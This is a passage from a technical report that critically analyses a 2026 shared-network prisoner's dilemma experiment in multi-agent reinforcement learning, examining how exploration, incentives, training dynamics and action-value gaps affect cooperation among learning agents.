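| **Agent chooses second action** | 2M − 1 | 2 |

The first action is better only if the partner chooses it more than two thirds of the time. Agents that initially choose it more often than that and explore little earn 2M each. If they explore enough, they switch to the second action and stay there after exploration stops, earning 2 each. With M at 50, exploration cuts their reward from 100 to 2. Changing the 0 in the table to 1.5 lowers the threshold to one third and reverses the effect. Agents that start with the second action then keep earning 2 if they explore little, but switch to the first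 action and earn 2M if they explore enough. In each game the payoffs stay fixed and learning converges with or without exploration.

The theorem proves only that such games exist. In other games, the effect of exploration can be harder to predict. In Battle of the Sexes, where two agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the result depends on when and how much each agent explores. Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated two agents with ten actions each from 100 starting points. The agents first settled on various solutions, but after a period of high exploration every run reached the best one. When one agent explored less in the same game, every run reached the same inferior solution, including runs that had started close to the best one.

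High exploration can also make learning look more orderly. In simulations in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), Q-learning always converged to a unique fixed point when the exploration rate was high enough, but its behaviour varied below a critical rate. Steady convergence to a poor outcome at high exploration therefore doesn't indicate a fault in a network.

### A less reliable reciprocator

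The second illustration returns to the repeated warehouse game. Suppose the partner copies the agent's last move with probability 1 − e and otherwise tosses a coin. Cooperating now costs the agent D. It also makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, by 1 − e, and a partner that cooperates is worth 1 + D more to the agent than one that defects, whatever the agent itself does then. With discount factor γ, cooperating pays if

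γ(1 − e)(1 + D) > D

With γ at 0.99, the value Weng and Lee use, cooperation is worthwhile only if e stays below about 0.91 when D is 0.1, 0.80 when D is 0.25, and 0.71 when D is 0.4. The largest D at which cooperation is worthwhile is 0.98 when the partner tosses a coin in half the rounds, and 0.11 when it does so in nine rounds out of ten. More random play lowers this limit even though the payoff table stays the same.

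The earlier robot with an action gap of 0.2 takes its preferred action 88% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 55% of the time at temperature 1. Choosing by coin toss in 24% of rounds would give the first rate, and in 90% of rounds the second, so the two temperatures correspond to e = 0.24 and e = 0.9. If the partner prefers copying by the same gap of 0.2, then at D = 0.25 cooperating with it earns a higher return than defecting at temperature 0.1 but not at temperature 1.

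The partner in this illustration does not learn, and two such partners would not be in equilibrium. The best response to a copier is to cooperate every time or to defect every time, depending on e, and never to copy. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a case where both agents learn. Their two Q-learners remember one round and act from the same table of eight values. The paper proves that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of this learning process only when exploration is small enough. In the warehouse game, with e again the share of coin tosses, their condition becomes

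γ(1 − e)(1 − e(1 + D)) > D

Noise now enters twice. The factor 1 − e is again the agent's influence on the next round. The second factor is how much more an agent expects to earn in a round when both intend to cooperate than in one when both intend to defect, and random actions shrink that difference too. The limits on e are therefore tighter than for the copying partner:

| D | Highest e at which cooperating with a copier pays | Highest e at which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium |
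|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Always defecting is an equilibrium at every level of exploration. When both agents choose entirely at random during training, it is the only one.

Bertrand and colleagues ran the learners 100 times at each combination of exploration rate and learning rate, with γ at 0.6 and optimistic starting values. Cooperation was most common when both rates were small. It never emerged when the agents took the action their table rated lower in 20% of choices. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the cooperative equilibrium, but with the payoffs in that experiment, the equilibrium exists until that rate reaches about 26%. At 20% the incentive to cooperate was weaker but still present, so the learning process must also have contributed to the failure. Exploration can therefore undermine cooperation both by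 changing the incentives and by disrupting learning, even when agents learn with a table.

Other work on simple Q-learners points in the same direction. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, list a low exploration rate, a high value on future rewards and a small learning rate among the conditions for two agents with one-round memory to cooperate. *Learned Collusion* (2023) reports that a lot of experimentation helps agents escape mutual defection but makes cooperation harder to sustain.

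In Weng and Lee's experiment, the harshest payoff at which agents cooperate falls as exploration rises. Both calculations in the table produce a boundary that falls in the same way without a network, so the fall is not by itself evidence that the network is the cause.

Exploration during training could still affect the cooperation that Weng and Lee measure after training, at a fixed low temperature, when partners are reliable again. In the Stag Hunt, exploration can decide which equilibrium agents reach, and they can stay there after it ends. The same could happen in the repeated dilemma. Agents that learned to defect while their partners were erratic would have no individual reason to stop once the noise subsided, because defecting is still the best response to partners that always defect.

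### From two players to a lattice

These calculations show that incentives could produce a falling boundary, but they cannot predict where it would lie in Weng and Lee's experiment. There, 900 agents sit on a grid, and each plays its four nearest neighbours and receives the average of the four payoffs. An agent then has much less influence over any one neighbour. Suppose each neighbour copies one of its own four neighbours, chosen at random, instead of always copying the same partner. Counting only the effect on the next round, cooperating pays if

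γ(1 − e)(1 + D) / 4 > D

At D = 0.25, the limit on e drops from 0.80 to 0.19. The limit would be somewhat higher if copying spread across the grid and returned to the agent's neighbours. How much higher depends on rules that the agents learn but that the illustration assumes.

The illustration also assumes a fixed partner policy, but in the experiment all agents share one network, so an update from one agent's experience changes its neighbours' behaviour. Softmax noise also varies with the action gap, so an agent may act almost at random in one situation and predictably in another, whereas e is the same in every situation.

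The argument's most important assumption is that agents reciprocate. If neighbours' behaviour did not depend on what an agent had done, defecting would give the higher payoff at every level of exploration, and more exploration would raise cooperation, as it does in a single round. Attributing the collapse to incentives would therefore require showing that agents that cooperate at low exploration cooperate less in response to a neighbour's defection.

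## The shared-network prisoner's dilemma experiment

In an experiment published in January 2026, Weng and Lee tried to show that sharing a network can itself destroy cooperation, even when the payoffs allow it and training is stable. They first measured how cooperation changes with exploration and payoffs. Then, to find out why it falls, they split the network, enlarged its input and examined its hidden layer.

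### One network for 900 agents

The 900 agents play on a 30 by 30 grid. In each step, an agent chooses one action and plays it against all four of its neighbours. Its payoff is the average from the four games, so it still gains D by defecting. For example, when D is 0.25, an agent with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 0.69 by cooperating and 0.94 by defecting.

All the agents act through one deep Q-network with a single hidden layer of 96 units. Its five input bits encode the agent's own last action and those of its four neighbours. The discount factor is 0.99. All transitions go into one replay buffer, which holds up to 90,000, and the network trains on random batches of 256 from it. The target network refreshes every 2,000 steps.

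Training lasts 95,000 steps, and the exploration temperature falls linearly throughout. Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by its *exploration strength*, the mean temperature over the first half of the decline. A schedule that starts at 1 and ends at 0.1 has an exploration strength of 0.775. Learning then stops, and the agents play another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10, so every policy is tested with the same amount of noise, however much its agents explored in training. The cooperation level is the share of cooperative actions in those last steps. D runs from 0.10 to 0.40, and Weng and Lee average the results for each combination of settings over 30 random seeds.

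### Cooperation falls as exploration rises

Cooperation declines steadily as either exploration strength or D increases. With weak exploration, it stays high even when D is large and the payoffs are harsh, but with strong exploration it drops quickly as D grows. For each exploration strength, Weng and Lee find the largest D at which the shared network still cooperates in more than 55% of actions. This boundary falls as exploration rises.

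They then fixed D at 0.25 and varied other settings. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed nearly the same decline, as did networks with different hidden-layer sizes, buffer sizes, discount factors, loss functions and optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes). Larger networks and larger buffers both raised cooperation under weak exploration, but none of the settings tested kept it high under strong exploration.

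Two interventions did change the pattern. In the first, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. The limit on D again fell at first, but then levelled off and partly recovered. In the second, they kept the single network and gave it either the current temperature or a coarse measure of training progress, or both, as extra input.

| Added to the five bits | Cooperation as exploration grows stronger |
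|---|---|
| Nothing | Falls steadily |
| Temperature | Slightly higher at first, then falls fast and ends below the unmodified network |
| Training progress | Much higher in a narrow middle range, then falls sharply |
| Both | Holds steady and rises slightly |

Weng and Lee also measured the action values after training. The average size of the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration rose, while the values themselves stayed bounded.

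### The case for a representational failure

Weng and Lee argue, partly by elimination, that the network caused the decline in cooperation. Unstable training should produce exploding values or erratic results, but the values stayed bounded, the action gap shrank smoothly, and the decline persisted when the optimiser and loss function were changed. If incentives were the cause, cooperation should change when the payoffs change, but it fell even at a fixed D. Noise during the test cannot explain the decline because the test temperature was always the same.

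The two interventions make the argument stronger than ruling out other explanations would on its own. Adding an input does not change the payoffs, and Weng and Lee also kept the learning algorithm, hidden layer and grid the same. If payoffs alone explained the decline in cooperation, two extra numbers should have made little difference, but when they were added, cooperation no longer fell as exploration rose.

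They also propose a mechanism in which an exploring agent disturbs its neighbours and the results enter the common buffer. Updates that favour defection in one part of the grid then change the policy everywhere, including where cooperation was working. The five bits make this worse, because four neighbours that cooperate reliably look the same as four that happened to cooperate while exploring. In this report's terms, the account combines interference with an information limit.

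The arguments for ruling out incentives and unstable training can both be challenged, because exploration can change which action earns more reward and a policy can drift while its values stay bounded. The interventions could still support the conclusion without those arguments, so the proposed mechanism is worth examining more closely.

### Can the network hold a cooperative policy?

Weng and Lee write that under strong exploration the shared representation eventually exceeds its capacity. The size of the input makes this very unlikely. Five bits form only 32 patterns, so a complete policy needs just 64 action values, two for each pattern, and the network can hold any such set. To see this, pick a pattern c and let one hidden unit compute

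max(0, 1 − number of bits that differ from c)

The number of bits that differ from pattern c is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so one of the network's ordinary units can output 1 for c and 0 for every other pattern. With one such unit for each pattern, the output weights can set all 64 values independently. This takes 32 hidden units, and the network has 96, so a limit on what the network can represent cannot explain the failure.

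The test of different network sizes also suggests that limited capacity did not cause the collapse. As exploration rose, cooperation fell to similarly low levels at every size. If capacity were the problem, larger networks should have kept cooperating at higher exploration rates. Weng and Lee conclude from this test that extra capacity does not prevent the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about capacity.

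Interference is still possible, because a network that can hold 64 independent values may not learn them independently. The patterns share hidden units, so a long run of updates from mostly defecting neighbourhoods could lower the value of cooperating in the rarer cooperative ones. This is the most plausible version of Weng and Lee's account. However, they infer the conflict between updates from its supposed effects, whereas Tessera and colleagues measured such conflict directly by comparing the updates.

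### How much the training data can disagree

All 900 agents share one network, so at any step they have the same weights and the same temperature. They therefore can't be at different stages of learning, which Weng and Lee say is partly responsible for the conflict. Only their surroundings differ. Two agents with the same five bits may have neighbours that face very different neighbours of their own, but the network has to give both agents the same values. This limit on information would also affect an agent that learned alone from the same five bits.

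The buffer hardly mixes records from different stages of training, because 900 agents fill its 90,000 places in 100 steps, about a thousandth of the training period. If the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1 over training, it changes by only about 0.001 in that time, so the records in a batch come from almost identical policies. The buffer also reuses little data. If the network trains on one batch per step, about three quarters of all transitions leave the buffer without ever entering a batch.

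Two of Weng and Lee's own checks are also evidence against old data as the cause. On the grid of 2,500 agents, the same buffer covers only 36 steps, yet cooperation declined in the same way. Larger buffers, which hold older records, raised cooperation when exploration was weak.

The target network stays frozen for 2,000 steps, twenty times the span of the buffer, so the network being trained learns from estimates that may be well out of date. Varying this interval would show whether that matters, but Weng and Lee did not do so in their appendix. They did not vary the learning rate there either, although their discussion lists it among the settings they tested. These are two of the first settings to change if one suspects unstable training, so their tests examine that explanation less thoroughly than the long list of settings suggests.

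A higher starting temperature increases exploration, but it also leaves agents less time to learn with reliable partners. If every schedule ends at 0.1, a run that starts at 0.3 spends the second half of training below 0.2, and the target network refreshes about 24 times in that half. A run that starts at 1 is below 0.2 only for the last ninth of training, with about five refreshes. Agents that learned to defect amid the noise may not have had time to change. Weng and Lee say that insufficient training is not the cause, but to establish this they would need to continue training for a long period at the final temperature.

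### Ten networks instead of one

The grouped networks are Weng and Lee's main evidence that sharing is responsible. But, as they acknowledge, grouped agents cooperate far less overall. To find a limit within the tested range of payoffs, they had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the grouped networks and below 55% for the single network. They argue that the different criteria do not matter because they compare only how each limit changes with exploration.

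That is a fair answer about where to set the threshold, but the low level of cooperation is itself a problem. If conflicting updates inside one network destroy cooperation, dividing the agents among ten networks should raise it. Instead, cooperation fell so far that the 55% criterion was no longer usable.

The trends are also hard to compare because cooperation near 15% has little room to fall, so a flatter curve may only mean that the agents already defect about as much as they can. Even the partial recovery could come from noise. At the test temperature of 0.10, an agent that values defecting 0.17 above cooperating will still cooperate 15% of the time. If stronger exploration in training reduced that difference to 0.10, the agent would cooperate 27% of the time while still preferring to defect. Weng and Lee found that action gaps narrow this way in the single network. If they also narrow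 in the grouped networks, the limit on D could recover without any agent learning to cooperate.

Splitting the network changes other things besides the amount of sharing. Each network learns from a tenth as many agents, and on average only one in ten of an agent's neighbours uses the same network as the agent. With a single network, a shift towards reciprocity reaches all of an agent's neighbours at once, so they immediately start to reward its cooperation, whereas with ten networks most of them have to learn reciprocity separately. Sharing may therefore help these agents cooperate by making their partners change in step with them.

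According to the paper's abstract, the failure disappears when agents stop sharing parameters. But in the experiment with grouped agents, each group of 90 still shares a network, and Weng and Lee concede in the discussion that the collapse persists at high exploration despite such measures. Testing the abstract's claim would require 900 separate networks, one for each agent.

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on fully separate learners. The study placed 2,500 agents on a grid, with the same form of payoffs and D set to 0.1. Each agent had its own table of action values, chose at random in only 1% of rounds and played two million rounds. Even so, cooperation was modest. It was highest when each agent had three neighbours, where agents cooperated for about 6 rounds at a stretch and defected for about 15. This works out at cooperation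 in nearly 30% of rounds. On average, defecting had a higher value in their tables than cooperating in every situation.

This was the mildest payoff in Weng and Lee's range, and the agents explored very little and shared nothing. The two experiments differ in ways that could affect cooperation. The tables of Ku and colleagues record how many neighbours cooperated but not the agent's own last action, so their agents cannot follow a rule such as win-stay, lose-shift. Their discount factor is also lower, at 0.9, and they found that cooperation became negligible at 0.7 or below. We cannot infer from their result how 900 separate networks would behave, but it shows that agents on a grid may cooperate little even without a shared network. It also makes the low cooperation of the grouped networks less surprising.

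Ku and colleagues also found a training problem. With up to twelve neighbours, an agent's table covers more situations, many of which the agent rarely encounters, so its learning remains incomplete and it keeps switching between actions. A higher learning rate raised cooperation in these larger neighbourhoods but lowered peak cooperation in the smaller ones. Even a table, where updating one entry does not change the others, can therefore fail because the agent has not learned enough about rare situations. A network trained on 32 patterns that occur with very unequal frequency could have the same problem.

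Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, simulated 40,000 agents on a grid, again with separate tables, and found cooperation most vulnerable at intermediate rates of exploration. The grouped networks' curve shows a similar dip and partial recovery, so it may be what separate learners ordinarily produce. The comparison is loose, though, because the agents of Li and colleagues also have reputations that affect their rewards and exploration.

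### Temperature and training progress as inputs

The steady cooperation with both added inputs is the most striking result in the paper. Weng and Lee take it as causal evidence that the original network failed because it lacked information about the stage of training. The inputs did cause the change, but there are two reasons why the information in them was probably not responsible.

Temperature and training progress give the network the same information. Within a run, the temperature falls in a straight line from the start of training to the end, so its value already determines how far training has progressed. Yet at strong exploration, the network given only temperature ended with less cooperation than the unmodified network, while the network given both signals kept cooperation steady. Missing information cannot explain this difference, so it must come from how the network learns from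 the two inputs.

The second reason is that both added inputs are constant during the test phase, when annealing is over and the temperature stays at 0.10. The enlarged network therefore chooses its actions using the same five bits as the original network, and 64 action values can describe its policy. The original network could have represented that policy exactly. It had the capacity and input to cooperate as well as the enlarged network did, but it did not learn to do so in training.

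The extra inputs might help training by letting the network adjust its value estimates over time without overwriting what it has learned. The value of cooperating changes as partners become less random. Without a time signal, the network can follow this change only by altering weights that it also uses for everything else. With an input that drifts slowly, it can make part of the adjustment through the weights on that input.

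An earlier experiment supports this kind of reading. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) trained teams of three or five agents, each controlling one soldier in the combat game StarCraft. They added nearly the same two numbers to the agents' input, the exploration rate and the training iteration, and called the pair a *fingerprint*. They wanted to fix the training problem caused by outdated records in the replay buffer. The fingerprint marks the age of each record, so the network can learn different values for different stages of training.

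The fingerprint greatly improved the performance of networks without memory. Recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the episode so far, gained less, and gained nothing in the three-soldier game. Foerster and colleagues explain that such a network can already estimate the stage of training from how randomly the soldiers have been moving. They confirmed this by predicting the exploration rate from the network's hidden state with a simple linear model.

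Their explanation does not directly apply to Weng and Lee's experiment, where the buffer covers only 100 steps and its records are all nearly the same age. But the same two inputs can fix a training failure in agents that share a goal, so an improvement from adding them in a prisoner's dilemma does not prove that the failure was one of representation.

Incentives could also explain part of the result, but not why temperature alone was insufficient. If defecting earns more reward while partners are erratic and cooperating earns more once they are reliable, a network that receives the temperature as input can learn a different response for each stage and be ready to cooperate when the noise subsides.

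### Clusters in the hidden layer

Weng and Lee also looked for signs of failure inside the network. They recorded the activations of the 96 hidden units, sorted them into two clusters and computed a *silhouette score*, which measures how clearly the clusters separate. For each recorded point the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the other cluster. A point at an average distance of 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the other scores 0.75. A point equally far from both scores 0.

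The average score rose at intermediate exploration and fell at strong exploration. Weng and Lee interpret the rise as convergence on a regime dominated by defection, in which most situations produce similar activations. They interpret the fall as a loss of structure, and conclude that the network can no longer maintain representations that support cooperation.

The score cannot support that conclusion, because the clustering ignores which action the agent took. Two clear clusters might separate cooperation from defection, or they might separate agents with many cooperating neighbours from agents with few. Weng and Lee say that the score measures clustering, not the separation of actions. The score also rose over a range in which cooperation was already falling, so a high score does not show that a policy is healthy.

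The small input also makes the score hard to interpret. A trained network produces one set of hidden activations for each of the 32 possible input patterns, so its hidden layer can yield at most 32 distinct points, and the score depends heavily on how often each pattern occurs. When almost everyone defects, most of the sample is copies of a single point, which form a tight cluster. When agents act almost at random, all 32 patterns occur and the points spread out. One network with unchanged weights could produce both results if the agents around it behaved differently, so the changes in the hidden layer may be a result of the fall in cooperation rather than its cause.

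Weng and Lee also plot the activations in two dimensions and colour each point by the chosen action. This plot has the same problem in another form. At the test temperature, an agent with similar values for both actions will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, which puts both colours on the same point. The colours then mix because the choice is close, even if the network represents every pattern separately. Comparing the 32 sets of activations directly, weighting them equally and labelling each by the action with the higher value, would avoid both problems.

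### The greedy test and the random networks

To confirm that noise in the test phase does not cause the decline, Weng and Lee repeated the test with agents that they say always take the higher-valued action, which is called *greedy* choice. Greedy choice corresponds to a temperature of zero, but they describe setting the temperature to 1. Under their softmax rule, that makes the agents noisier than in the main test, where the temperature is 0.10.

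The reported results suggest that the description may be wrong. At temperature 1, an agent cooperates 20% of the time only if it values defecting 1.39 above cooperating. Weng and Lee found near-zero gaps at strong exploration, which would make an agent cooperate about half the time, but they report that cooperation fell to low values. If the agents actually chose greedily, the check supports their claim that the harm happens during training. All three explanations would still be possible, because incentives, instability and interference can each affect what the agents learn.

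The paper is also inconsistent about how network structure affects cooperation. In the overview of their results, Weng and Lee write that random networks eliminate cooperation, but when they gave each agent four neighbours chosen at random from the whole population, cooperation was almost the same as on the grid at every level of exploration. Only a *small-world* network, which is mostly local but has some long-range links, kept cooperation low throughout. They attribute this to rapid mixing across the population under a shared value function.

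Long-range links can reduce cooperation even when agents don't share a value function. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave each of 32 agents its own deep Q-network. The payoffs were equivalent to a D of 0.25, the value Weng and Lee used in their comparison. They started from a regular network with four links per agent and rewired some of the links at random. The more links they rewired, the more often both partners defected. Both partners defected in fewer than 60% of interactions when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but this could exceed 90% when the path was shorter than 3.

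Mixing is a doubtful explanation for Weng and Lee's small-world result, because the random network also connects distant parts of the population and cooperation did not suffer there. The number of neighbours may matter more. Every agent in the random network has exactly four, whereas Weng and Lee fixed only the average at four in the small-world network. If they built it by the usual random rewiring, some agents have more neighbours and some have fewer, but the input has places for exactly four. An agent with six neighbours would then receive payoffs that depend on two agents whose actions it cannot see.

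## What gaps between action values can show

As exploration rose in Weng and Lee's experiment, the gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. They conclude that the network gradually lost the ability to distinguish the two actions by value. That conclusion depends on which gap they measured, because researchers use "gap" for three different quantities.

### Three measures with one name

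For an agent that can cooperate (C) or defect (D) in situation s, the *signed action gap* is

g(s) = Q(s, C) − Q(s, D)

The *signed action gap* g(s) is the agent's estimated value of cooperating in state s minus its estimated value of defecting. It is positive if the agent values cooperating more and negative if it values defecting more. The *unsigned action gap*, |g(s)|, measures the strength of this preference but not its direction. With more than two actions, researchers usually subtract the second-best action's value from the best action's value. The result is never negative, so it also doesn't show which action the agent prefers.

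The *cross-agent value gap* compares agents instead of actions. If agents i and j receive observations oᵢ and oⱼ of the same situation, it is

| max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − max Qⱼ(oⱼ, a) |

where each maximum is over that agent's own actions. Two invented cases show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Robot 1 values C and D at | Robot 2 values C and D at | Signed action gaps | Cross-agent value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
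| **Case A** | 10 and 8 | 8 and 10 | +2 and −2 | 0 |
| **Case B** | 100 and 98 | 20 and 18 | +2 and +2 | 80 |

In case A, the robots' highest action values are equal but belong to opposite actions. In case B, cooperating has the higher value for both robots, although their estimates of expected reward differ widely. The unsigned action gap is 2 for every robot in the table.

### From a gap to a cooperation rate

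At temperature 0.1, an agent with an unsigned gap of 0.25 cooperates either 92% or 8% of the time, depending on which action has the higher value. An agent with a gap of zero cooperates 50% of the time, and this indifference should not be confused with defection.

An average unsigned gap of G over all the agents' choices limits their cooperation rate to between 1 / (1 + exp(G / τ)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−G / τ)). The rate is lowest when every gap is negative and equally large. Making these gaps unequal while keeping the same average raises the rate, because widening an already wide gap changes behaviour very little.

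| Average unsigned gap | Possible cooperation rates at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45% to 55% |
| 0.05 | 38% to 62% |
| 0.10 | 27% to 73% |
| 0.25 | 8% to 92% |

These limits depend on the gap divided by the temperature, so a gap means little unless the temperature is known. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for softmax policies from separate training runs. By a standard measure, the divergence between two such policies is at most twice the largest difference between their action values, divided by the temperature. No such bound holds for greedy agents. Changing the gap from +0.01 to −0.01 lowers cooperation from 52% to 48% at temperature 0.1, but from 100% to 0% under greedy choice.

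### Small gaps are normal

Interest in action gaps began with the observation that agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explained that a greedy agent needs only the right order of values. He proved that the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest estimation error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ describes how the action gaps in the task are distributed. If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

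*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, but the mistake also does less harm. This reasoning holds for one agent making one mistake, but in a repeated dilemma a small gap can separate very different outcomes.

Suppose a robot's partner follows win-stay, lose-shift, with D at 0.25 and γ at 0.99. Steady cooperation returns 100. If the robot defects once, it earns 1.25, then both defect for a round and earn 0, and then cooperation resumes, for a total of 99.26. The signed action gap is only 0.74, even though cooperation is an equilibrium and always defecting would return about 63. If the same error reversed the gap in both robots in every situation, both would always defect and earn 0.

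The gap is much smaller than these losses because, as *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out, it measures only the loss from departing from the best policy once. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a remedy based on the same observation in *Increasing the Action Gap*. In their example, an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a one-half chance of ending up in a bad state forever, or abstain and earn nothing. Abstaining is better by a tiny amount ε, so an error of that size is enough to make the agent eat whenever it can. Their modified update assumes that an agent that returns to the same situation will repeat its action. This widens the gap to ε / (1 − γ/2), nearly double when γ is 0.99, without changing which action is best. Because the gap depends on the update used, gaps from different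 learning algorithms are not directly comparable.

Large values make small gaps harder to learn. An agent that earns 1 in every round has a value of 100 when γ is 0.99. If cooperating is worth 100 and defecting 99.75, overestimating the value of defecting by 0.3% raises it to 100.05 and makes defecting look better. Overestimating both values by 0.3% leaves cooperating ahead, so only errors that differ between the actions can reverse their order.

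These proportions are realistic. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 in the Atari game Seaquest, with an average value of about 15. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the chance of a wrong choice as the probability that errors in the two action values favour the worse action by more than the gap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a gap of 0.25 reverses 4% of the time when each has a standard deviation of 0.1, 28% when it is 0.3 and 43% when it is 1. Chen and colleagues add that wrong choices change which experience the agent collects next, so even errors that average zero can affect training.

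Reversals are common in practice. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared networks before and after a single update and found that the preferred action had changed in about 10% of situations. The median guess among more than fifty practitioners was that such a change would take 1,000 updates. In Pong, about 5% of preferences still changed with every update after performance had stopped improving. Using a learning rule that widens action gaps or replacing the deep network with a linear one substantially reduced these reversals, but holding the training data or the targets fixed did not.

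All of this happened with a single agent, so frequent reversals do not require conflicting updates from several agents. Reversals can also help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues found that agents could often learn well with no other source of exploration.

### What can shrink a gap

At least five different processes can shrink the average gap between cooperating and defecting.

| Cause | How it shrinks the gap | Evidence that would point to it |
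|---|---|---|
| Real indifference | Both actions lead to nearly the same return | Trial runs that begin with each action earn the same on average |
| Noisy partners | Partners reciprocate less reliably, so cooperating brings less reward | The gap widens when partners become steadier and the agent has time to relearn |
| Poor estimation | The network has not learned a difference that exists | Trial runs earn different returns although the estimated values are close |
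| Interference | Updates for other agents or situations pull the two values together | The gap widens when those agents or situations no longer share weights |
| Different situations | Agents spend more time where the choice matters little | The gap within each situation stays the same |

Noisy partners have an effect that an unsigned measure can hide. For the copying partner that tosses a coin in a share e of rounds, the signed gap is

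g = γ(1 − e)(1 + D) − D

With D at 0.25 and γ at 0.99, the signed gap is 0.99 when the partner is perfectly reliable, zero when e is about 0.80, and −0.25 when the partner always tosses a coin. The unsigned gap therefore shrinks and then grows again as the agent moves from a clear reason to cooperate to a clear reason to defect.

Poor estimation can widen the gap between two action values as well as shrink it. Independent random errors in the two values widen the average unsigned gap. If the true gap is zero and each error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is about 0.34. Slow learning narrows the gap. Value estimates almost always start near zero and may need many updates to reach their true size, as *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) explains. Both values can rise together long before the network learns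 the small difference between them.

Interference can occur whenever a network uses the same weights for different situations. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update on one batch also changes a network's output for situations outside that batch. A limited input can have a similar effect. If cooperating is better by 0.4 for half the agents and worse by 0.4 for the other half, but all of them receive the same input, the best single estimate of the gap is zero.

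The average gap between action values can change without any change in the network if agents encounter a different mix of situations. Suppose the gap is 0.60 among cooperative neighbours and 0.05 among defecting ones. The average gap is 0.49 if agents spend 80% of their time among cooperators, but 0.16 if they spend 20% of their time there.

Such a change can also prevent the agent from correcting its estimates. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes an agent in a four-room maze that changed its policy based on early, inaccurate values. It began to avoid certain areas, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected those values.

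### The shrinking gap in the shared-network experiment

Weng and Lee report the average unsigned gap with D at 0.25, measured after learning had stopped. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps strong preferences in opposite directions from cancelling out, but the resulting measure cannot show whether the agents preferred to cooperate or to defect.

Weng and Lee describe the result both as "indifference between strategic alternatives" and as convergence to low cooperation. At the test temperature of 0.10, these descriptions conflict. Agents with an average gap of 0.02 between action values cooperate at least 45% of the time. For cooperation to fall to 20%, the average gap must be at least 0.14. The 55% threshold they use to define collapse is also close to random choice, since an agent cooperates that often when it values cooperating only 0.02 above defecting.

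The low cooperation in the follow-up test would suggest that most gaps were slightly negative, but only if the agents chose greedily, which is unclear.

Real indifference is unlikely to explain an average gap close to zero. With such a gap, agents would cooperate about half the time, so all 32 input patterns would occur regularly, and the average could be that small only if the gap were small in nearly every pattern. Agents would then hardly react to what their neighbours did, so cooperating would earn no reciprocity and would simply lower an agent's payoff by 0.25. If the values were accurate, the gap would therefore be about −0.25, and the agents would defect 92% of the time.

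A gap near zero would mean that the network's values were wrong for the population it controlled. This would support Weng and Lee's view that the payoffs alone do not explain the result, but it would not show that sharing a network caused the error. Interference could have brought the values close together, but so could slow learning, or the network might not yet have revised values it learned from noisy partners.

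If the average gap levelled off at around 0.1 instead of 0.02, incentives could still explain the failure to cooperate. Neighbours that reciprocate weakly could offset part of the 0.25 an agent loses by cooperating, leaving a modest but accurate preference for defecting.

The average value can also be checked against the cooperation rate. Each agent that cooperates adds 1 to the pair's total reward, so the average reward per agent per round equals the cooperation rate. With γ at 0.99, accurate values should average roughly 100 times that rate, or about 80 if agents cooperate 80% of the time and 20 if they cooperate 20% of the time. Weng and Lee report that the average value fell at first and then levelled off with mild variations, while cooperation continued to fall. If that continued fall was large, the values no longer matched what the agents earned, even though they stayed bounded, as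 Weng and Lee emphasise.

Measuring the gaps only at the end of training also cannot rule out instability. A network whose ranking of the actions reversed with every update could still have small gaps and bounded values when training stopped. A single measurement cannot show whether a gap opened early and then closed, which interference might cause, or never opened, which slow learning might cause. Under any of these explanations, a change in the patterns that agents encountered could account for part of the decline.

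### When agents disagree about value

Gross and colleagues use the cross-agent value gap to find situations where cooperating agents are likely to fail. They reason that agents trained on a shared reward should expect similar returns from the same situation. To calculate the gap, they take the difference between the best values of each pair of agents and add up these differences. Two agents form one pair and six form fifteen, so totals from teams of different sizes are not comparable.

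They set a separate threshold for each set of trained agents, at the 90th percentile of the total disagreement measured at the start of 25 episodes. They then run an episode only if the total disagreement at its starting position exceeds that threshold. This check needs one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. With only 25 calibration episodes, the share of starting positions selected averaged 13% instead of the intended 10%, and in most calibrations it was between 4% and 25%.

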